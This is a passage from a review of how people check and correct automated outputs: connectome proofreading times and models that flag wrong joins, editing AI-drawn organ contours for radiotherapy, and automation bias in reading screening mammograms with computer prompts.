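The FlyWire project produced the first wiring diagram of an entire adult fly brain. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes how fly research groups began by proofreading the neurons they were interested in. Teams at Princeton and Cambridge then did most of the rest, with help from volunteers. Brown and colleagues cite the project's estimate of 33 person-years of proofreading. Berg and colleagues estimate 44 person-years for the male fly, whose map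 also includes the nerve cord.

The time per neuron depends on how many hours count as a person-year. Huang and colleagues convert 200,000 tasks, at 200 a day, into about four person-years, which implies a year of 250 working days, or 2,000 hours. Xenes and colleagues equate 3,600 hours with 2.5 person-years, which implies a year of 1,440 hours.

| Map | Neurons | Person-years | Minutes per neuron (2,000-hour year) | Minutes per neuron (1,440-hour year) |
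|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire, female brain | 139,255 | 33 | 28 | 20 |
| Male brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | 44 | 32 | 23 |

These correction times don't show how long it would take to trace the same neurons by hand, but they mean that automation saves labour if manual tracing takes more than about half an hour per neuron. It very likely does, because FlyWire's map has about 390 synapses per neuron. Someone marking them all by hand in 28 minutes would have just over four seconds for each, with no time left to follow the branches.

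FlyWire's proofreaders made about three million edits, or roughly 22 per neuron, according to Li and colleagues. Assuming a working year of 2,000 hours, each edit took about 80 seconds. NeuVue's 44 proofreaders made more than 40,000 edits in 3,740 hours, or about 5.6 minutes per edit. NeuVue's edits were mostly cuts to false merges, while FlyWire's included both cuts and joins. The gap therefore fits the view that false merges take longer to fix. But the projects also differed in animals, software and staff, and NeuVue spent much of its time having several novices judge the same case.

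The male fly map is still far from complete after 44 person-years. Proofreaders checked every fragment with more than 100 synaptic connections, and the neuron counts match those from earlier maps. But only about 40% of the synaptic connections have both ends on a proofread neuron. Most of the missing ends are on the receiving side. Proofread neurons account for 42% of synaptic sites on that side, compared with 94% on the sending side.

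This may be enough for many purposes. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that the FlyWire and hemibrain maps largely agree on strong connections where they overlap, although they come from different flies. A connection made of many synapses is still visible if some of them are missing. The evidence is weaker for connections of only a few synapses, which one lost fragment could remove from the map entirely.

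### Checking only the likeliest candidates

Huang and colleagues used proofreaders' past decisions to reduce the number of new decisions needed. Their system, Autoproof, is a neural network that uses the image around two segments to predict whether a proofreader would join them. They trained it on 40,000 decisions from focused proofreading of the male fly and tested it on another 20,000. Adding information about the segments' shapes and shared connections improved the predictions slightly.

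About 4,000 of the 20,000 test pairs belonged together. At one setting, the network found at least 90% of the true joins, and at least 90% of the pairs it selected were correct. A proofreader who checked only the 4,000 highest-scoring pairs would therefore find about 3,600 true joins and reject 400 wrong ones. On this basis, the paper claims that proofreaders could get 90% of the benefit for 20% of the work. Its conclusion mistakenly calls this a 20% reduction in time, but the paper's own figures show an 80% reduction.

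The remaining 16,000 pairs would contain about 400 true joins, so a proofreader who kept checking would look at about 40 pairs to find each one, compared with about 1.1 in the first batch. Stopping after the first batch makes sense if the time has a better use, but it leaves about 400 false splits in the map. Huang and colleagues say the saving involves no loss of accuracy, but this is true only of false merges, because a person would still approve every join.

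The result comes from replaying old decisions. It assumes that likely and unlikely pairs take equally long to judge, and that proofreaders wouldn't change how they work. If they learned that nine out of ten pairs they saw were correct, they might approve pairs too readily.

### Accepting 200,000 joins after an audit

Huang and colleagues then let the network make joins that nobody checked individually. They applied it to about a million orphan fragments with 10 to 100 synapses each, which proofreaders would otherwise have left alone. The software listed the proofread neurons next to each fragment, and the network scored each possible join.

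To test how reliable the scores were, the team drew a random sample of 2,000 proposed joins. One proofreader marked the unambiguously correct ones. That proofreader and a second one then judged each of the rest as correct, incorrect or impossible to tell from the image. The team used the first proofreader's judgements to choose a minimum score with an expected error rate below 3%, and accepted 200,000 joins that reached it. This saved about four person-years of orphan linking.

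An error rate of 3% would mean about 6,000 false merges among the 200,000 joins. The joins added 309,000 sending sites and 2.4 million receiving sites to the map, or 13 to 14 sites per join. If the false merges involved fragments of average size, about 80,000 sites are now assigned to the wrong neuron, out of some 360 million that the software detected in the male fly. Overall, the joins raised the share of connections with both ends on an identified neuron by 1.3 percentage points.

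Teams tune their software to avoid false merges, but the 6,000 accepted here are much smaller than the ones in the mouse data. Attaching a fragment with a dozen synapses to the wrong neuron does less damage than fusing two whole cells. Without the automatic joins, all 200,000 fragments would have remained unattached.

Checking each join would also have taken a long time for each mistake found. At a 3% error rate, a proofreader would check about 33 joins to find one mistake. That would take about 80 minutes at the orphan-linking rate of 2.4 minutes each, or 50 minutes if judging a proposed join takes only a minute and a half. Individual review is worthwhile only if a wrong join loses the map's users more time than that, not counting the repair. It probably doesn't for most small fragments, although it could in a study of one particular neuron.

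All of this depends on the 3% estimate. With 2,000 joins in the sample, chance would move the figure by less than a percentage point either way, and by somewhat more once joins below the chosen score are left out. The auditors' mistakes are a more serious concern. The two proofreaders disagreed about some joins, and the error rate depends on whether the unclear ones count as right or wrong. The second proofreader didn't see the joins that the first had marked as unambiguously correct, so the audit would miss any wrong joins among them. Proofreaders are also susceptible to automation bias when they audit proposed joins, as in ordinary review.

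### How well people and models spot each error

Brown and colleagues tested whether general-purpose AI models could do this kind of review. For false splits, they showed the models a pair of segments and asked whether to join them. For false merges, they showed one segment and asked whether it contained a wrong join. They took the correct answers from proofreaders' edits to the FlyWire and MICrONS maps. For comparison, trained students answered about 50 questions of each kind.

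The models and students saw only 3D views of the segments' surfaces. Li and colleagues later ran a similar test with slices of the original microscope images, which show the membranes between cells. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score about 50%. The two tests used different questions and images, so only scores from the same test are directly comparable.

| Test and reviewer | False splits, fly | False splits, mouse | False merges, fly | False merges, mouse |
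|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface views: trained students | 84 | 90 | 74 | 80 |
| Surface views: o4-mini, with its best instructions | 75 | 79 | 63 | 62 |
| Surface views: ResNet-50, a small image network trained for the task | 72 | 67 | 77 | 80 |
| Microscope images: GPT-5.6 Sol, given four examples | 74 | 74 | 68 | 66 |
| Microscope images: Claude Opus 5, given four examples | 66 | 76 | 62 | 68 |
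| Microscope images: Qwen3.5-9B, trained for the task | 87 | 93 | 80 | 85 |

The students found false merges harder to recognise than false splits, so false merges may take longer to find as well as to repair. Each student score could be off by about ten percentage points because there were so few questions. ResNet-50 showed the opposite pattern, so false merges may not be harder for every kind of reviewer.

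The models also made different mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, approved almost every proposed join, while o4-mini rejected many. Two models with the same overall score could therefore leave people with very different errors to correct, either a map full of false merges or cells left in pieces.

Training on proofreaders' decisions has helped more than using newer general-purpose models. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected more than 716,000 expert decisions from fly, mouse, zebrafish and human tissue. They report that an image-recognition model trained on these decisions reached human-level accuracy for both kinds of error. Li and colleagues report that a version using only microscope images had a balanced accuracy of 94.2% for false splits and 91.1% for false merges. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on cases with an error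 and its accuracy on cases without one.

Even at these accuracies, accepting every answer isn't safe. Suppose the model is right 94.2% of the time on both kinds of case, and one candidate pair in five really belongs together, as in focused proofreading of the male fly. Out of 1,000 pairs, it would approve 188 of the 200 true joins and 46 of the 800 false ones, so about a fifth of its joins would be false merges. The problem gets worse when errors are rare. If one location in a hundred contained a false merge, a model with 91.1% accuracy would raise about ten false alarms for every false merge it caught. A team can avoid most of these mistakes by acting only on the model's highest scores, as Huang and colleagues did, and leaving the rest to people.

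Accuracy also falls on unfamiliar tissue. When Li and colleagues tested models trained only on fly and mouse tissue on human tissue, the best score for false merges was 77%. *ConnectomeBench2* reports that the difference between new images and the training data can predict where its model will become less accurate and its confidence less reliable. A team starting on a new species could use that difference to decide where to check more closely, but would still need some proofreading decisions from its own data to test the model against.

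### Finding synapses the software missed

An automated map can trace neurons correctly and still get their synapses wrong. In the male fly, about 18% of the synapses the software detected were false, and it missed about 19% of the real ones. In *SynAnno*, Lauenburg, Troidl and colleagues describe an interface they built to correct such errors in maps of human brain tissue.

SynAnno splits proofreading into detection, categorisation and correction. The proofreader first checks a grid of small images, each centred on a suspected synapse, and marks any that seem wrong or uncertain. A second screen shows only the marked images, so the proofreader can compare them, say what is wrong or change a label back to "correct". The proofreader makes repairs on a third screen, where a neural network can extend an outline drawn on one slice to the others. A 3D view of the neuron shows which parts the proofreader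 has covered.

Any image that the proofreader leaves unmarked counts as correct when the next page loads. This saves clicks where the software is reliable, but the record doesn't show whether anyone checked an unmarked synapse. Proofreaders can also mark a synapse as "unsure." Some of the experts who tried SynAnno thought this option prevented forced guesses, while others worried that people would use it to avoid hard decisions, and one participant may have done so during a trial.

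The grid contains only the synapses the software detected. To find missing ones, the proofreader has to review a section of a neuron, then follow its branches through the original images and look for synapses with no label. The experts found this the most demanding part of the work. All seven agreed that SynAnno supported their workflow and that its labels were intuitive, but only four said the same about adding missing synapses. Some wanted to add them in a separate stage, because switching between judging labelled synapses and searching for unlabelled ones made them lose focus.

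Lauenburg and colleagues say in their abstract that SynAnno significantly speeds up proofreading and reduces errors, but their evidence is interviews, a short survey and four case studies with one expert each. They didn't time the same work with and without the tool or count the errors that remained.

Li and colleagues measured how accurately models identify synapses by marking a location in each image and asking whether a synapse was there. With four examples to learn from, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79% on fly tissue and 56% on mouse, while the best models trained for the task scored 86% and 96%. These scores measure only how well a model judges a location someone has already marked, which SynAnno's experts found to be the easier part of the job.

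## Editing automated organ outlines for radiotherapy

Radiotherapy researchers have timed clinicians outlining organs both from scratch and from a machine's draft, whereas the neuron maps have correction times but no matching from-scratch times. Editing the draft often takes about half as long as drawing by hand, but for a few organs it takes longer.

### From outline to dose

Radiotherapy treats cancer by aiming beams of radiation at a tumour. Before treatment, the patient has a CT or MR scan, which produces a stack of cross-sectional images called slices. A clinician outlines each important structure slice by slice, and the outlines together make a three-dimensional shape called a contour. Depending on the hospital, the clinician may be an oncologist, a radiation therapist or a dosimetrist (a specialist in planning the dose).

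Planning software then looks for a set of beams that gives the tumour the prescribed dose and keeps the dose to each healthy organ below a limit. It applies each limit to the organ's contour, whether or not the contour matches the organ. If a contour leaves out part of the brainstem, the plan may send too much radiation through that part, and the dose calculated for the brainstem won't include it. If the contour is too big, the plan may give the tumour too little radiation.

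Healthy organs look fairly similar from one patient to the next, and published guidelines define their boundaries. Tumours vary much more, and Trimpl, Campbell and colleagues point out in *Deep learning-assisted interactive contouring of lung cancer* (2024) that this makes it hard to assemble a representative set for training software. A tumour can also be hard to tell apart from collapsed lung on a scan, because the two have about the same density. The consequences of an error differ too, since a contour that misses part of the tumour raises the risk that the cancer will come back. Most of the timing studies below deal with healthy organs.

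### How long editing takes

*Geometric accuracy and time efficiency evaluation of a deep learning auto-segmentation system* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) timed three oncologists in Taiwan on 50 patients with head and neck cancer. For each patient, one oncologist outlined the organs by hand and also edited the software's outlines. Editing reduced the average time from 35.3 minutes to 24.7, a 30% drop. The software covered only some of the organs, and for those the time fell by almost half, from 21.8 minutes to 11.2. The saving is 10.6 minutes in both cases, but the percentages differ because the total includes 13.5 minutes that the oncologists still spent drawing the other organs. Even if the software's outlines had been perfect and needed no checking, the total would have fallen by only 62%.

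In *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring*, Søbstad, Sulen and colleagues (2025) had eleven dosimetrists each outline 12 organs in the same 20 patients. They took a median of 55 minutes per patient by hand and 17 minutes when editing the software's contours, a 69% reduction. Processing the scan and importing the results took another ten minutes, which lowers the reduction to 51%. Those ten minutes matter if a clinician is waiting, but not if the software runs overnight.

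Most of the editors in that study had also drawn contours for the same patients by hand, and familiarity can distort such comparisons. Jullian, Paquier and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Comprehensive evaluation of ProtegeAI Prostate 2.0 auto-segmentation*, with one observer and 25 prostate patients. Drawing by hand was almost two and a half minutes faster when the observer had already edited the software's version of the same scan. Overall, drawing took 12 minutes 25 seconds and editing took 8 minutes 13 seconds. Because the observer drew half the patients after editing them, the true time saved by editing was probably larger.

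Savings in routine work may be smaller. Dobson, Thomas and Guerro Urbano (2026) used eleven months of timestamps from a London cancer centre's records to compare contouring before and after the centre introduced AI. Prostate contours were ready somewhat earlier, but the timing of gynaecological contours didn't change significantly. For prostate work, AI saved about three hours of clinician time a week, or 9% of the planning workload. Timestamps are a rough measure because they include interruptions, and staff don't always use the system fully.

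### Machine run time is not editing time

Papers that count only the software's run time report much larger savings. *Evaluating deep learning auto-contouring for lung radiation therapy* (2025) reviewed 40 studies, 24 of which reported contouring times. Fourteen of those 24 gave the software's run time without the time needed to adjust its output.

In *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk in Head and Neck* (2026), outlining ten organs took 21.2 minutes by hand and 20 seconds with the software, a saving of 98% before any corrections. Once clinicians had checked and adjusted the outlines, the total rose to 9.25 minutes and the saving fell to 56%.

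*Feasibility study of U-Net-based automatic segmentation of pelvic bone marrow* (2026) compares 4,152 seconds for drawing a cervical cancer target by hand with 46 seconds for automatic delineation. Automatic delineation took 43 to 50 seconds for every structure, from the top of a thigh bone to the whole bowel, although the hand-drawing times differed by a factor of about 20. Times that included human editing would hardly be so uniform, so these are almost certainly the software's run times and don't show how much of an oncologist's time it saves.

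### Why savings differ

The share of organs that the software covers explains part of the variation, as in Chen and colleagues' study. Clinicians also differ in how fast they draw, so a department can't assume that its own staff will save the average amount of time. In a 2022 comparison of three doctors, the median time fell by 11 minutes for the fastest (from 18 to 7), by 23 for the second (from 33 to 10) and by 27 for the slowest (from 38 to 11). *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool for male pelvis CT* (2021) found savings of 34% to 55% among five oncologists using an older kind of software, which fits contours from earlier patients to the new scan.

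The time saved by editing also depends on how long each organ takes to draw. Delopoulos, Marschner and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and clinical evaluation of an in-house thoracic auto-segmentation model*, timed two senior physicians in Munich who were preparing real treatments for lung cancer. The physicians edited the software's contours for 11 patients and drew by hand for another 11. The median total time was about 25 minutes by hand and 12.5 minutes with editing. The two lungs account for about 11.6 minutes of the difference, since each took more than six minutes to draw and around half a minute to edit.

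The Munich planning system had no automatic tool for outlining lungs. *Clinical assessment of a novel machine‐learning automated contouring tool for radiotherapy planning* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), an Australian study with different planning software, found that a radiation therapist needed only one and a half to two minutes to draw a lung. A hospital whose planning software already outlines lungs well would save much less time than the one in Munich.

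Correcting an automated outline is also faster than drawing a new one for breasts. *Evaluation of deep learning-based autosegmentation in breast cancer radiotherapy* (2021) reports that correction cut the time for nine organs from 37.4 minutes to 6.4, and the time for each breast from about six minutes to just over half a minute.

Clinicians also decide how much to fix. The oncologists in Chen and colleagues' study did not try to correct every error. They considered how far the organ was from the high-dose region and how serious the complications might be. This is a sensible use of their time, but it means that two hospitals with the same software and equally fast staff could report different time savings because one leaves more errors uncorrected.

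### Organs that are quicker to draw

A draft can save time on average yet be no help for some organs. In Jullian and colleagues' prostate study, the result for individual organs ranged from 11 seconds lost to 1 minute 45 seconds saved. For two of the 25 patients, the observer took two to three minutes longer with the software. The figures below, from other studies, are average times in seconds for individual organs (medians for Delopoulos and colleagues).

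| Organ | Study | Drawing by hand | Editing the software's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left lung | Delopoulos and colleagues | 384 | 28 |
| Oesophagus | Hu and colleagues | 183 | 30 |
| Oesophagus | Delopoulos and colleagues | 146 | 161 |
| Trachea | Delopoulos and colleagues | 72 | 87 |
| Left bronchial tree | Delopoulos and colleagues | 70 | 86 |
| Bladder | Hu and colleagues | 67 | 66 |
| Rectum | Hu and colleagues | 76 | 102 |
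| Larynx | Hu and colleagues | 69 | 125 |

Only the larynx took significantly longer to edit than to draw from scratch, and the other slowdowns could be due to chance. Editing the larynx was slower because the Australian department includes the thyroid cartilage in it, while the software left the cartilage out and started the organ higher up. The therapist had to make moderate or major edits in all eight patients. A department that knows about such a mismatch can turn off automatic outlining for that organ and draw it from scratch, rather than spend time checking a draft that is bound to be wrong.

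The two results for the oesophagus show that the same organ can be easy to edit in one setting and hard in another. The Australian therapist accepted the software's version unedited in all five patients, while the Munich physicians spent slightly longer on editing than on drawing. The two studies used different software and scans, and the stakes also differed. The therapist was working on old scans, while the Munich physicians were preparing contours for treatment, which Delopoulos and colleagues argue makes people stricter. *Clinical evaluation of deep learning and atlas‐based auto‐segmentation* (2022) also found that editing the oesophagus took slightly longer than drawing it by hand, at 4.0 minutes compared with 3.6.

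The bowel is another likely candidate for redrawing from scratch. Grossi, Munoz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Deep Learning-Based Auto-Contouring Software Achieve Accurate Pelvic Volume Delineation*, tested Limbus Contour, a commercial program, on 52 prostate patients. The software's outlines matched oncologists' well on the bladder but poorly on the bowel, where they included irrelevant structures. This result concerns accuracy rather than time, but *A clinical evaluation of the performance of five commercial artificial intelligence contouring* (2023) reports that correcting the bowel took up to 206 seconds, about as long as drawing it.

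### Drawing and looking

When software outlines a tumour, the clinician still has to check the outline against the scan. Trimpl and colleagues recorded mouse movements to measure time spent drawing separately from time spent looking. Nine clinicians outlined ten lung tumours with ordinary tools and with an AI tool, at least a week apart. They used the AI tool first for half of the tumours. With the AI tool, the clinician drew the tumour on one or more slices, and the tool predicted its outline on the rest. The computer logged time spent dragging the cursor to draw or edit as active time and all other time as observation time.

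The AI tool reduced active time by 23% but left observation time unchanged. The average total fell only from 22 minutes to 19, because observation took up most of the session. Observation made up nearly 60% of the time with either method according to the paper's abstract, but 67% with ordinary tools and 74% with the AI tool according to the detailed results. If observation time stayed the same, a session with a tool that did all the drawing would still average 13 to 15 minutes.

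The clinicians spent only part of this time studying the scan. Many of the intervals logged as observation lasted less than a second, with the mouse almost constantly moving, so the clinicians were probably scrolling, zooming or changing tools. Some of the longest intervals were probably interruptions, such as checking email, though the analysis left out any break longer than 85 seconds. A better interface could reduce some of the scrolling and clicking. Researchers would need to track the clinicians' eyes to tell how much of the remaining time was spent checking.

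The time savings also varied widely between clinicians and cases. One clinician's median active time fell by 63%, while another saved no time. In one case, a clinician spent more than twice as long drawing and editing with the AI tool as without it.

Organ outlines seem to need less checking than tumour outlines. In Jullian and colleagues' study, the observer first reviewed the software's contours to judge how much correction each needed, then corrected them. The review averaged 1 minute 55 seconds, a little under a quarter of the total, and the corrections took 6 minutes 18 seconds. The observer must have kept checking while making the corrections, so the review time is a minimum for the time spent checking.

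### What overlap scores miss

Developers usually test contouring software by measuring how closely its contours match a person's. The most common measure is the Dice similarity coefficient:

Dice = 2 × shared volume ÷ (volume of A + volume of B)

The Dice score measures how much two contours overlap. It is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they share no volume. If each encloses 10 cubic centimetres and they share 8, the score is 0.8.

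The score depends heavily on the organ's size. If the software draws a ball-shaped organ one millimetre too small all round, the score is 0.92 for an organ 40 millimetres across but 0.59 for one 8 millimetres across. Researchers often add the Hausdorff distance, which measures the largest gap between the two surfaces, but a single stray corner can make this distance large.

Neither measure reliably predicts whether a clinician will accept a contour. Hu and colleagues' software scored an average of 0.90 for the bladder, yet six of the ten bladders needed moderate or major edits. It averaged about 0.5 for the optic nerves, but the therapist left them unedited in seven of eight patients. The software had outlined the full length of the nerves, while the therapist's contours covered only the slices that mattered for the treatment. The spinal canal contours also differed in length, and trimming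 the software's to match the therapist's raised the score from 0.69 to 0.85.

Chen and colleagues asked the oncologists to rate each unedited contour from 1 (more than five minutes of work) to 5 (usable without changes). They compared the ratings with both measures for 14 organs, which gave 28 correlations. Only four were statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests, and the strongest was 0.42, where 1 is a perfect correlation. On average, the oncologists rated the lower jaw as usable with slight changes, despite an overlap of 0.41. They rated the brainstem slightly lower, despite an overlap of 0.87, probably because radiation damage there is so serious. A single oncologist rated each patient's contours, and nobody had validated the scale.

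The results are similar for actual editing times. Delopoulos and colleagues compared six measures of geometric change with stopwatch times and found weak or negligible correlations for most organs. The aorta, oesophagus and left lung were exceptions, but the researchers saw no way to predict which organs would be exceptions. Like edit distance, an overlap score doesn't include the time spent looking. It also doesn't reflect how the changes are spread out. A thin error on 40 slices may need 40 small repairs, while a thick error of the same volume may need only a few.

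### Do editors drift towards the machine's version?

Clinicians agree more when they start from the same draft. In Søbstad and colleagues' study, the spread in overlap scores fell by 44% when staff edited the software's contours instead of drawing their own. The average score against a reference contour was nearly the same for hand-drawn contours (0.85) and edited ones (0.86), and lower for unedited ones (0.81).

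The software's draft may have improved agreement by preventing unusual mistakes. Two of the 2,629 hand-drawn contours were in entirely the wrong place, and the software made no comparable error. But agreement would also rise if automation bias led everyone to accept the same fault. A fault in how the software outlines an organ can recur in every patient who has that organ outlined, whereas a clinician's slips vary from patient to patient. The software drew the brainstem and spinal cord wider than the dosimetrists did, and the people editing its outlines largely kept the extra width.

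Chen and colleagues found that an edited contour can differ widely from one the same person draws unaided. For the lower jaw, the edited contour had an overlap of 0.98 with the software's version but only 0.42 with the one the same oncologist drew by hand. The software often left out the upper part of the jaw near the joint. The oncologists may have judged this part too far from the beams to matter, or settled for a draft that looked good enough. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out the second explanation.

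The Munich study supports the same conclusion. In earlier tests, the software's contours for the trachea had a median overlap of 0.59 with contours that physicians had drawn by hand, but in clinical use the overlap with the physicians' final contours was 0.88. Delopoulos and colleagues think that physicians followed the software more closely when the organ was not near the tumour. High overlap with edited contours is weak evidence of accuracy, because the overlap is perfect whenever a reviewer changes nothing.

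A better test compares the final contours with contours that experts draw without seeing the draft. Abdulkadir, Luximon and colleagues (2023) did this for pelvic organs in *Human factors in the clinical implementation of deep learning-based automated contouring*. Three experts outlined 20 cases, ten from before the clinic introduced the software and ten from after.

| Organ | Slices left unedited | Software and hand-drawn contours, in testing | Software and final contours, in the clinic | Final and expert contours, before the software | Final and expert contours, after the software |
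|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right femoral head | 96% | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Left femoral head | 95% | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Bladder | 60% | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Rectum | 68% | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The last four columns are overlap scores. The planners' outlines clearly moved closer to the software's. For the femoral heads, the tops of the thigh bones, this made the outlines more consistent and, if anything, more accurate. For the rectum, agreement with the experts fell slightly, but with so few cases the change could be due to chance. Moving closer to the software's version can therefore improve the outlines of one organ and perhaps worsen those of another in the same clinic.

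Asking doctors whether a contour is acceptable is a weaker test. *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas based segmentation tool for male pelvis* checked for automation bias by having oncologists judge hand-drawn and edited contours without knowing which was which, and found no significant bias. This suggests the edited contours were good enough to use, but it can't rule out drift, because clinicians may accept two quite different versions of the same organ, as Chen and colleagues' oncologists did with the jaw.

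The tumour experiment shows less sign of a shift. Trimpl and colleagues combined the nine clinicians' contours into a consensus for each method, and in the two cases they illustrate, the consensus contours were never more than three millimetres apart. The clinicians agreed more closely in the places where they usually differed most. The tool extends what the clinician has already drawn, so the clinician forms a view of the tumour before seeing the tool's output.

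### Effects on dose

A contour error matters to the patient if it changes the radiation dose. Søbstad and colleagues made a treatment plan for each patient from the reference contours, usually with a total dose of 66 to 68 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed radiation). They then calculated the dose the same plan would give to the organs as drawn in the other sets of contours. For the brainstem, the maximum dose differed from the reference by an average of 2.5 Gy with hand-drawn contours, 2.7 Gy with edited ones and 3.0 Gy with the software's unedited ones. Editing made little difference on average, though individual patients varied more.

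These figures may understate the risk because the researchers didn't make new plans from the other contours. In practice, the planning software would shape the beams around whatever contour it received, including any errors.

The location of a contouring error matters more than its size. The software's contours for the cochlea, in the inner ear, differed greatly from the hand-drawn ones, but this had a negligible effect on the average dose when the tumour was far enough away. Near the edge of a beam, where the dose changes steeply, a small error in the brainstem could be serious. Søbstad and colleagues suggest that staff could review some structures quickly or leave them out. The choice should depend on where the tumour is, since an organ that is safe to skip in one patient may lie next to the target in another. Chen and colleagues didn't calculate doses, so they say their time savings can't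 show that the contours are safe.

Abdulkadir and colleagues looked for harm in a clinic's first 30 cases with the software. An experienced planner reviewed the final contours and found four faulty slices in two patients, all with a low chance of affecting the dose enough to require action. The researchers concluded that automation bias was present but had little harmful effect on treatment planning. However, even with no serious errors in 30 patients, the true rate could be as high as one in ten.

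## Reading screening mammograms with computer prompts

In breast screening, software marks suspicious places on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A reviewer, called a reader and usually a radiologist, then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Fixing an error takes almost no time, because readers can ignore a wrong mark and make up for a missing one by recalling the woman. Nearly all of the correction time goes to checking, and a whole reading often lasts only about half a minute.

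### Two kinds of checking

Screening programmes invite women who have no symptoms, and readers find cancer in roughly four to six of every thousand. A reader can dismiss a false prompt by examining one spot, but has to search the whole image to find a cancer that has no prompt. Readers who rely on the prompts to guide their search risk missing such cancers, which are omission errors. Recalling a healthy woman because of a false prompt is a commission error.

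Each of these errors has its own measure. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall. If five women in a thousand have cancer, a reader with a sensitivity of 80% recalls four of them. With a specificity of 98.5%, the reader also recalls about 15 of the other 995, who do not have cancer.

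### Computer-aided detection

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first software of this kind, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), in 1998. Early tests on selected mammograms were promising. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms that had originally been judged clear. Of the 120 women, 31 later had an interval cancer, which is one diagnosed between screening rounds. With CAD, the radiologists found the cancer in 42% of readings of these women's mammograms, compared with 32% without it. They also recalled the women in 24% of readings of the healthy women's mammograms, compared with 17% without CAD.

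Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues then studied CAD in everyday practice, following 222,135 women who had 429,345 mammograms at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), a press release from the US National Institutes of Health, summarises their results. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during the study. With CAD, these facilities recalled about a third more women and sent 20% more for a biopsy, but the number of cancers they found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per thousand mammograms. The researchers estimated that for each extra cancer found with CAD, an extra 156 women were recalled and 14 had biopsies they didn't need.

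Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0% at the seven facilities. But only 156 of the women whose mammograms they read with computer-aided detection (CAD) had cancer, so the rise could be due to chance, and the true effect of CAD could also be larger than the rise.

By the time these results came out, CAD was already spreading quickly. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used CAD for 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms. In 2015, researchers from the same consortium as Fenton published a larger comparison of 323,973 women and 271 radiologists. It used digital mammograms, which had largely replaced film.

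| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per thousand mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The extra false alarms seen in the earlier study were absent, but CAD still showed no benefit. Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. The researchers advised caution about this result because it came from a subgroup, and radiologists may have used CAD more often for difficult cases. But it fits an earlier experiment by Taplin and colleagues, in which radiologists were less likely to recall a woman with a visible abnormality if CAD had not marked it.

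The number of false marks probably explains part of the disappointment. On an optimistic estimate, CAD could help readers find one extra cancer per thousand women, but they would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it. That gives them little reason to take any single mark seriously.

CAD did better as a substitute for a second reader. In many European programmes two people read every mammogram, while in the United States usually only one does. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a trial with 31,057 women in England, most of whose mammograms were read both by two people and by one person using CAD. Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers, and one reader with CAD found 198. The single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%. These results don't conflict with the American studies, which tested whether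 CAD improves a single reader's work. The English trial suggests that CAD's value lay in saving a second reader's time.

### A simulated AI with planted errors

Current software uses neural networks and marks far fewer healthy areas, so readers have better reason to trust it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when that trust is misplaced. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale from normal to highly suggestive of cancer. The experimenters chose a suggested grade for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

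The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on whether the suggestion was right. The group sizes come from a 2023 press release by the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. The last column is calculated by applying each group's two rates to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct grades, suggestion right | Correct grades, suggestion wrong | Correct grades over the 40 |
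|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who accepted every suggestion without looking at the images would have scored 70%. On this calculation, only the very experienced group did better, and only slightly. The other two groups rejected some correct suggestions and accepted most of the wrong ones.

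Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so we don't know how the same radiologists would have graded the 12 images without one. Some of the fall from 80% to 20% could be because those images were harder, or because correct suggestions helped on the others. Neighbouring BI-RADS grades can lead to the same treatment, so a wrong grade isn't always a missed cancer. Sánchez adds that the study measures how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how they work with a real product. Real products should also be wrong less often than 12 times in 40.

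Experience protected readers more fully in a simulation with written cases. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented case reports, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was badly wrong, junior trainees chose the right next step in 45.3% of cases, down from 77.3%. The rate for senior trainees hardly changed, at 89.3% compared with 90.7%. But the reports described each abnormality in words, so the trainees only had to weigh the evidence against the AI's estimate, while readers of real mammograms have to find that evidence first.

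### Cancers the software left unmarked

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested that harder task with commercial software and real mammograms. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases while a camera tracked their eyes. They read all the cases unaided, then read them again six weeks later with Lunit's software, which marked any region it scored 10 or more on a suspicion scale from 0 to 100.

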